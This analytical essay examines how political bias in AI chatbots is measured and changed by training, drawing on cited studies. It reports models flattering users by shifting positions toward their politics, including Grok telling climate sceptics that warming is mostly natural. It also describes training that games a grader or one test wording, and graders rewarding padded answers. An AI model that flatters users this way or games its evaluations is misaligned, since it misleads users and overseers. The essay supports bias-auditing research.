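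Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal whenever the model gives no view of its own, even if it explains both sides at length. Such an answer is not a refusal under the usual definition of gatekeeping bias. Claude's uneven treatment is therefore better described as statement bias, because it was more willing to take a side with one group of users, although the side varied.

An average can also hide a change between versions. With refusals scored as 5, xAI's Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But Grok's positions with strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7, while it continued to agree with conservatives.

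Even separate scores for each group can miss bias that appears earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral models declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already sympathized with the user during the small talk. By the user's last statement before the question, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. Those replies would have given a user a fair idea of which side the model was on before it declined to answer.

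Timoneda also asked the models whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question with nothing at stake. Every model moved toward the user's taste, including those that refused to take sides on abortion, so an inability to adapt to the user doesn't explain their refusal.

### A fourth kind of bias, or three kinds measured across users

One response is to add a fourth kind, user-dependent bias, to the three from the press. Sycophancy would then have its own category, and auditors would be more likely to look for a bias that studies of newspapers could not have found.

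A fourth category for "user-dependent" bias would overlap with the other three. If a chatbot refuses conservatives more often than liberals, the refusals are already gatekeeping bias, and the new category would count them again. It would also group together faults that need different fixes, such as telling each user what they want to hear and refusing to talk to conservatives.

The alternative is to keep the three kinds and measure each across users. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this is practical in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models for a short opinion on a news item that contained evidence for both the left and the right. The prompts included a description of the user's political type, the user's opinion on the issue, both, or neither. Three model graders then checked each answer for several kinds of bias, using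 a list inspired by OpenAI's. These included omitting one side's facts or arguments, which is gatekeeping bias, and treating one position as the only defensible one, which is closer to statement bias.

| What the model knew about the user | Answers that omitted one side's case | Answers that treated one side as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political type | 20% | 30% |
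| Opinion on the issue | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

Both faults became more common as the user revealed more, so neither can be used as a general measure of sycophancy. Their rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the prompt asked for an opinion.

The type of information also matters. Models that shifted most in response to a political label tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 was among the most responsive to labels, but it shifted away from opinions that users stated without a label. An auditor who tested only stated opinions would have missed the model's deference to labels.

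For each kind of bias, an auditor can report the average over users and the gap between liberal and conservative users. Suppose a chatbot's answers on the death penalty have a length index of 0.2 for liberals and −0.2 for conservatives. The average is zero, so the chatbot has no overall coverage bias, but the gap is 0.4 because it gives each group more coverage of its own side. If the index were 0.2 for everyone, the average would be 0.2 and there would be no gap.

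A model can give users different answers without being biased. Voters in Texas and Maine should get information about different candidates, and a lawyer who asks about the death penalty may want more case law than a teenager does. Comparing answers is a fair test of political bias only if the users differ in their politics and in nothing else that bears on the question. Researchers can easily arrange this with invented users, but it is difficult with real ones.

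CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment using the real accounts of 160 American ChatGPT users in five states, just before the November midterms. Each user asked the same election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. This design captures what ChatGPT had learned about people through ordinary use, which a scripted biography cannot. But memory also includes jobs, towns and hobbies, so a difference between the answers need not be political.

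Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, reports that graders found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But answers with memory on differed in structure from those with memory off, including in how they cited government websites. An audit that counted only endorsements would have missed these differences.

Escalation is statement bias that varies with the user's politics, so measuring the three kinds across users captures it. Invalidation also counts as statement bias if "each side" includes the user who holds the view. A chatbot that reprimands opponents of the death penalty for their language but excuses its supporters treats one side less favourably, even if it describes the punishment in the same words to both. On that reading, the three-way division used for the press needs a wider definition of statement bias and a second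 set of users, but not a fourth kind.

### False claims

Neither the press division nor OpenAI's list includes factual errors. An answer on the death penalty could give each side 100 words, describe both respectfully and recommend neither, but falsely state that no American court has ever sentenced an innocent person to death. That error helps one side, but a count of refusals, a length index and a test for tone or endorsement would all miss it.

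Many errors, such as a wrong election date, have no political direction, so an auditor who checks accuracy should also check which side the errors favour. If an auditor found 40 politically relevant errors and 30 of them helped the left, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2 percent of the time. That model would have a lean as well as an accuracy problem, while a model with a 21 to 19 split would have only the accuracy problem.

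Accuracy can depend on the user too. Timoneda's conversations included questions on climate change, with answers scored from 0 to 10, where 10 means that humans are causing serious warming. Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Gemma took a position in little more than half of its answers to sceptics, compared with nearly all of its answers to everyone else, but the positions it gave sceptics stayed close to the scientific consensus. Withholding a true conclusion, as Gemma often did, is a form of gatekeeping bias, but detecting the false information in Grok's answers requires checking the facts.

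GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer, differing by less than 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 had agreed with users about abortion, so a model that does this evidently doesn't have to agree with them on matters of fact too.

### Whether each kind can vary alone

The other premise to test is that each kind of bias can vary while the others stay fixed. Statement bias clearly can, since changing only "could" to "should" added an endorsement to the answer about the court ruling. Coverage bias can too, since a model can write more about one side in the same even tone.

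Gatekeeping bias is less independent. A model that leaves out one side entirely also pushes the length index to its extreme, and a refusal leaves no text in which to measure coverage or tone. A change in what the model includes therefore affects both coverage and statement bias, although either of those can change without affecting what it includes.

This matters in practice when a model rarely answers. Timoneda estimated how far each model's position on abortion moved with each step on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users. GPT-5.5 moved 0.79 points per step toward the user, based on 649 answers. Claude moved 0.30 points, but it had taken a position in only 65 answers. Timoneda then calculated how much, at most, the missing answers could have changed these estimates. GPT-5.5's figure could have been anywhere from 0.32 to 1.08, so it would still have moved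 toward the user. Claude's could have been anywhere from −2.55 to 2.59, so it could have moved either toward the user or away.

The three kinds of bias also tend to occur together. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, when users stated an opinion, the answers that moved furthest from the model's usual stance were more likely to omit one side's case and to say what people ought to do. This is unsurprising, since there is less reason to include the other side's case in an answer that argues for one side.

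But biases that tend to occur together can still be different. Without the Washington Post's instructions, GPT-5.5's answers usually presented right-leaning arguments with substance but still tended to favor the left. A developer who checked only whether both sides appeared would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

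## Which kinds of bias training can change

The fourth and last premise is that gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias each have a separate cause and remedy. If so, a developer can fix one-sided refusals without changing the tone of the answers. Otherwise, training aimed at refusals may also change the depth and tone of the answers, for better or worse.

### How post-training changes an answer

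Developers usually combine several post-training methods, often starting with example answers. People or another model write good answers to many thousands of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it did with raw text. It picks up whatever the examples have in common, including habits that nobody intended. If most of the examples on the death penalty open with wrongful convictions, the model will tend to open with them too.

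Developers often train the model next on preference comparisons, in which raters choose between two answers. They usually train a reward model on these choices, but they can also skip it and directly make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Either way, the model learns only from differences between the two answers. If both leave out the case for retribution, the rater's choice carries no information about retribution.

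A grader with written criteria can also supply the rewards. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the grader scores each of them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used this method to reduce political bias. For open requests such as "Tell me about gun control", they multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness:

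| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model writes one answer of each of the first four kinds. The average reward is 6.25, so only the balanced, substantive answer becomes more probable. But if all four answers are slightly slanted, they all get a reward of 6, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

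Training on comparisons or rewards can only select among the answers available. If a model never mentions retribution in its practice answers about the death penalty, rewards can't reinforce that argument, but an example answer used for training can include it.

### What a training signal can detect

Refusals are the easiest to train away, because a grader can easily recognize most of them and the penalty can be large. For requests such as "Tell me how good gun control is", Phan and colleagues used a reward that ranged from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. Their training cut refusals from 4 percent to zero on a separate set of prompts.

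Meta reported a similar drop in 2025, from refusing 7 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics with Llama 3.3 to below 2 percent with Llama 4 (Axios, *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). Meta also reported that Llama 4 had unequal refusals in less than 1 percent of responses, according to interest.co.nz, and that it showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok.

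Llama 4 refused 9 percent of the prompts in Anthropic's test, but that test used different prompts and its own definition of a refusal, so Meta's and Anthropic's figures could both be right. Meta's figure for unequal refusals doesn't record which side each one favoured, so it can't show whether the remaining ones favoured one side overall. Matching Grok is weak evidence of neutrality, because Americans in 2025 judged Grok's answers to be among the most left-leaning. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the goal of reducing refusals, telling Axios that they are an important part of making a model usable for many people.

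Open endorsements are nearly as easy to penalize, because a grader can check whether the answer tells the user what ought to happen. But a fault that is easy to detect can still remain after training. OpenAI found that personal opinions were among the most common forms of bias in its own models.

Depth is harder to train, because training rewards whatever the grader scores as deep. If the grader gives longer answers higher scores, the model will learn to pad. Anthropic found that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes accepted answers just because they called an issue complex. That error makes an audit's score wrong, and in training it would also teach the model to write more such answers.

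Bias in word choice and in the selection of arguments is even harder to change through training, because it may appear only across many answers. Suppose a model writes that supporters of the death penalty "claim" something in 60 of 100 answers, and that opponents "claim" something in 40. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 7, so a gap of 20 is probably a real bias. But no single answer is at fault, so a grader that reads them one at a time has little to penalize.

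Phan and colleagues found a partial solution. For each topic, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two answers that looked neutral but deliberately leaned left or right. The grader then placed each new answer on a scale between these two anchors, with the highest reward at the midpoint. This gives the grader something to compare a single answer with. But if the right-leaning anchor is milder than the left-leaning one, the midpoint is off-centre, and training will teach the model to give slanted answers as if they were balanced. The choice of model to write the anchors also matters, since the two versions GPT-5.5 wrote were indistinguishable or only faintly different on 55 percent of topics.

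Training may work better on open statements of bias than on subtle ones. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), a paper on bias about social groups rather than politics, cites research in which further preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Arya, an openly conservative chatbot, may be a political example, since it often gave only left-leaning arguments.

Training can only partly change a model's choice of sources. When a chatbot searches the web, a separate retrieval system selects the pages it receives. If a search on the death penalty returns eight pages from abolitionist groups and two from victims' organizations, training could teach the model to cite two of each or to search again in different words. It can't make the model cite a page that the search engine doesn't index or that blocks the search tool. This is the clearest case of a bias with its own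 cause and remedy. OpenAI could not detect it in its evaluation, which excluded web search.

### Where the slant enters

When Meta announced Llama 4, it attributed the left lean of leading models to "the types of training data available on the internet", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke*. Meta had not disclosed the data it used for Llama 4, so outsiders couldn't check this explanation for that model.

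Researchers can check this for OLMo 3 because its developer publishes its training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from each training stage and used language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training stage | Documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
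|---|---|---|
| Raw text, main stage | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Raw text, final stage | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The raw text leaned left, and the post-training data contained less political content but leaned further left. The labelling missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher. Before any post-training, the model leaned left on the eight policy areas tested, though less consistently.

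The stances in the data also closely matched the model's own, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. This is weaker evidence of the data's influence than it looks, because the stances in different models' raw-text collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with those in its own data, and those correlate at 0.96 with the stances in a collection it wasn't trained on, then the model must also correlate with that other collection at 0.77 or more. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what would happen if someone changed the data.

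Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bias between countries. They compared seven base models with the chat versions the same companies made from them. They gave each model descriptions of clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and made it choose which country had acted more justifiably.

Most base models were close to neutral on China. After post-training, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would expect from their developer's home country. The three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1. The evidence for a general pattern is weaker, because seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one about an eighth of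 the time, and several of the other Chinese models ended up near neutral.

The two studies tested different subjects, so both may be right. Base models are also poorly suited to multiple-choice tests, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base model may have preferences the test didn't reveal.

The same problem affects *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, July 2025), which gave 12 scales of political attitudes to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found the chat version 11 percent more liberal on average. Most of that difference comes from a scale on sexism, where the two versions differed by 95 percent of the range. Without that scale, the average difference is about 3 percent. The chat version was more conservative than the base version on four scales. The base model also gave the most liberal possible answers on one scale and almost the most authoritarian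 on another, which looks more like a habit of answering than an ideology.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, March 2026), a role-playing test, found almost no difference between another pair of models, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen. It placed models in 20 scenarios, such as a friend's reaction when their city becomes a sanctuary for migrants, and scored the values in their responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The base version scored 25.7 and the post-trained version 26.1, but scores varied so much between scenarios that the result is compatible with a true difference of eight points in either direction.

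Letting the models write freely shows a change that a forced-choice questionnaire would miss. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used the same Llama pair as Neuman and colleagues but had both versions complete sentences from their opening words. The base model took sides, though not always the same one. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but completed a sentence on abortion access by calling it a right. The chat version described Medicare for All and listed arguments for and against abortion access. Post-training had therefore removed much of the open endorsement from the model's ordinary answers.

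Tam also looked inside the models. She had used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the chat version's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Along that direction, the base model's readings varied across prompts more than four times as widely as the chat version's. But the chat version still had the direction, and pushing the model along it had produced partisan text in her earlier work. She concludes that the training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the answers, and she suspects that a user's apparent politics could reconnect it. That would fit the sycophancy that Timoneda and others measured, though Tam studied only one small model and did not test this link.

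Knowing the training stage at which a bias appears may not be enough to identify its cause. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of two OLMo models. The preference jumped in one model when DPO began but never appeared in the other, which went through the same sequence of stages. The first model's DPO comparisons ranked chat answers, while the second's ranked reasoning on problems. The content of the comparisons apparently made the difference, so it is too crude to say that preference training causes bias.

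A reward meant for something else can also introduce slant. Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024, according to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), that optimizing for truthfulness amplified left-leaning tendencies in larger models. They examined the rewards that models gave to political statements, including one that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen. Fact-checking can't settle that statement, so a reward that depends on its political side measures more than truthfulness. The models they studied are now old, but developers still reward accuracy, and they would be wise to test such rewards for political lean before using them.

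Most plausibly, raw text supplies the arguments and associations, and post-training largely determines which of them reach the user. The evidence doesn't tie each kind of bias to its own stage of training. Most of these studies made models pick a side or rated the values the models expressed, which comes closest to measuring endorsement. They didn't measure how deeply answers covered each position or what they left out.

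### Why a new version is not an experiment

A new model being less biased than the company's previous one doesn't by itself show that training reduced the bias, because the two may differ in raw text, size, post-training, safety filters and system prompt all at once. Llama 4's lower refusal rate and OpenAI's 30 percent reduction in bias both come from comparisons of this kind.

A newer version of a model can also do worse than an older one without anyone intending it. Phan and colleagues asked successive models to praise and criticize each subject in 50 political pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Their "sentiment consistency" score is higher when a model uses similar rhetoric for both subjects. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47 percent and the later Grok 4.3 scored 25 percent. We can't tell from these scores which change between the versions caused the drop.

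Comparing a base model with its chat version is better because both learned from the same raw text, but it treats all of post-training as a single step. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of how models rate toxic language, found that its own before-and-after comparison could not isolate the cause, and suggested keeping pretraining fixed while varying the post-training recipe.

When one model is run with and without a system prompt, its weights stay the same, so any systematic difference in its answers comes from the prompt. Phan and colleagues ran this comparison on Claude Opus 4.7, using the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for its chatbot. With the instructions, sentiment consistency rose from 39 to 51 percent, but the helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 percent, as many answers went from fully to partly helpful. The instructions made the rhetoric more even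 but the answers less substantive, and the neutrality instruction that made American readers see less slant may have the same drawback.

Such a test shows how much a company can change without retraining the model. It can't show where the remaining bias came from, or that only training could remove it, since different instructions might reduce it further.

### Training one model toward balance or away from it

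The strongest evidence comes from experiments that start with one model and change only its training. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half were the open requests whose rewards appear in the table above. The other half were requests for praise or criticism of a position or person on one side, and on these the model was rewarded only for helpfulness.

| Measure | Before | After |
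|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |
| Policy preferences when forced to choose | −8.1 | −5.0 |

The last row gives the model's score on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden scores −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney +9.5. The training moved the model toward the centre, but it remained well to the left. A model can therefore learn to treat requests from both sides almost equally and still prefer one side's policies when it has to pick. This supports at least measuring endorsement separately from depth and refusals.

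The experiment is less informative about separate remedies, because its scores mix the three kinds of bias. The faults counted in the sentiment score include omitting facts (gatekeeping), giving one side more space (coverage) and using loaded words (statement bias), so the score's 41-point rise doesn't show which faults became rarer. The helpfulness score is officially called "helpfulness consistency", but it is an average over all answers. A model that scored 100 percent on left-wing subjects and 60 percent on right-wing ones would get the same 80 percent as a model that scored 80 on both. Such a gap could have been large when the score was 52 percent, but there is little room for one at 95 percent.

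A perfect sentiment score may not be a sensible goal either. Some of the 50 pairs are hardly equivalent, so a fair model would describe the two items in them differently. Examples are systemic racism and rugged individualism, and the supermarket chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel.

Training can also make a model less even-handed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from progressive and conservative viewpoints, then gave it Anthropic's test. Its even-handedness fell from 82 to 50 percent. Because the articles came from both sides, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model now leaned one way. It had learned to write partisan articles, and its answers to paired prompts no longer matched.

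In another version of the experiment, each training prompt carried a label stating the article's viewpoint. When tested with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training, the model scored 65 percent. This recovered almost half of the lost even-handedness, although the training data included no balanced examples. Labels assigned at random gave no such benefit. The model had apparently learned to associate the slant with the labels, so it produced less slant when the label changed.

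### When one bias replaces another

The partisan training also cut refusals from 8.7 to 3.8 percent of answers. A developer who tracked only refusals would have considered the training a success, although the model's answers became much less even-handed. This is an example of substitution, where training reduces one kind of bias but increases another.

Penalizing refusals can replace a gatekeeping bias with a coverage bias. Suppose a model refuses the conservative request in 20 of 100 matched pairs and treats both requests equally in the other 80. A developer penalizes refusals until they stop, but the 20 new essays are three sentences long and full of caveats. The conservative users are a little better off, though much less so than one would conclude from the refusal rate alone.

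Phan and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for only one of their two goals could meet it at the expense of the other. A model rewarded only for balanced rhetoric could hedge on everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness could argue uncritically for whatever the user wants. Their older results show a hint of this trade-off. Claude 3 Opus had a fairly high sentiment score of 49 percent but a helpfulness score of only 24 percent, while the later Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30 percent on sentiment and 59 percent on helpfulness. Because this compares different model versions, it can't show that one change caused the other.

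Substitution is not inevitable. The model that Harris and colleagues trained with accurate labels refused only 0.5 percent of the time and was more even-handed than the one trained without labels. Phan and colleagues improved both their scores, probably because their reward for open requests multiplied its components, so a useless answer earned a low reward even if it was balanced.

These results only partly support the premise about remedies. Each kind of bias needs its own measure, and source selection may need a fix outside the model. But the same training can change refusals, depth and tone together, so a developer who tries to fix one has to check the other two afterwards.

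### Training to the test

A developer can also raise a model's score without making it fairer in ordinary use. If training rewards balanced answers to "Argue that gun control is good", the model may learn to balance only its answers to requests that begin with "Argue that" and still slant the rest.

An experiment on non-political preferences suggests why this is a danger. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that have many good answers but that a model nearly always answers the same way. Asked for a random popular butterfly, for example, one model always chose the monarch. They also asked each question in 30 everyday settings, such as which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Only about a quarter of the preferences held across these settings. Those "deep" preferences more often came from the raw text, and they were harder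 to remove. Further training designed to make answers more varied reduced them by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 points for the "shallow" ones that depended on the wording.

If political slant behaves similarly, an audit that uses one wording will detect many shallow biases, and training will remove those first, so the audit score would improve faster than the model itself. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with contested political questions, where preferences may be deeper or shallower than preferences about butterflies.

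The two political experiments differ in how closely their training prompts resemble the test. Harris and colleagues wrote new training prompts but used the same topic categories and task types as Anthropic's test. That suits their purpose of comparing training methods, but it makes their scores a poor guide to how the model would answer a differently worded question. Phan and colleagues trained on different prompts from those in Anthropic's test, so the rise from 82 to 98 percent shows that the improvement carried over to new wording. However, most of Anthropic's prompts and half of the training prompts are requests for one side's case. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model answers open questions, and no evidence of how it answers a user who reveals their politics over a long conversation.

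Training can also overfit to the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards in Phan and colleagues' experiment, but sentiment consistency rose with other graders too, by 41 points with GPT-5.5, 37 with Claude and 25 with DeepSeek, compared with 39 with Gemini. The improvement was therefore not specific to Gemini's grading, although its size depended on the grader. All four graders used the same list of faults that guided the training, so they would probably miss the same omissions.

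A better check changes the topics, the wording and the grader separately. Suppose a model scores 80 percent for even-handedness on three sets of prompts before training. After training, it scores 96 percent on the prompts used in training, 94 percent on the same requests about new topics, and 83 percent on open questions about the old topics. The training has carried over to new topics but hardly to new kinds of request. A developer who published only the first result would report a gain of 16 points, even though the gain on open questions was only three.
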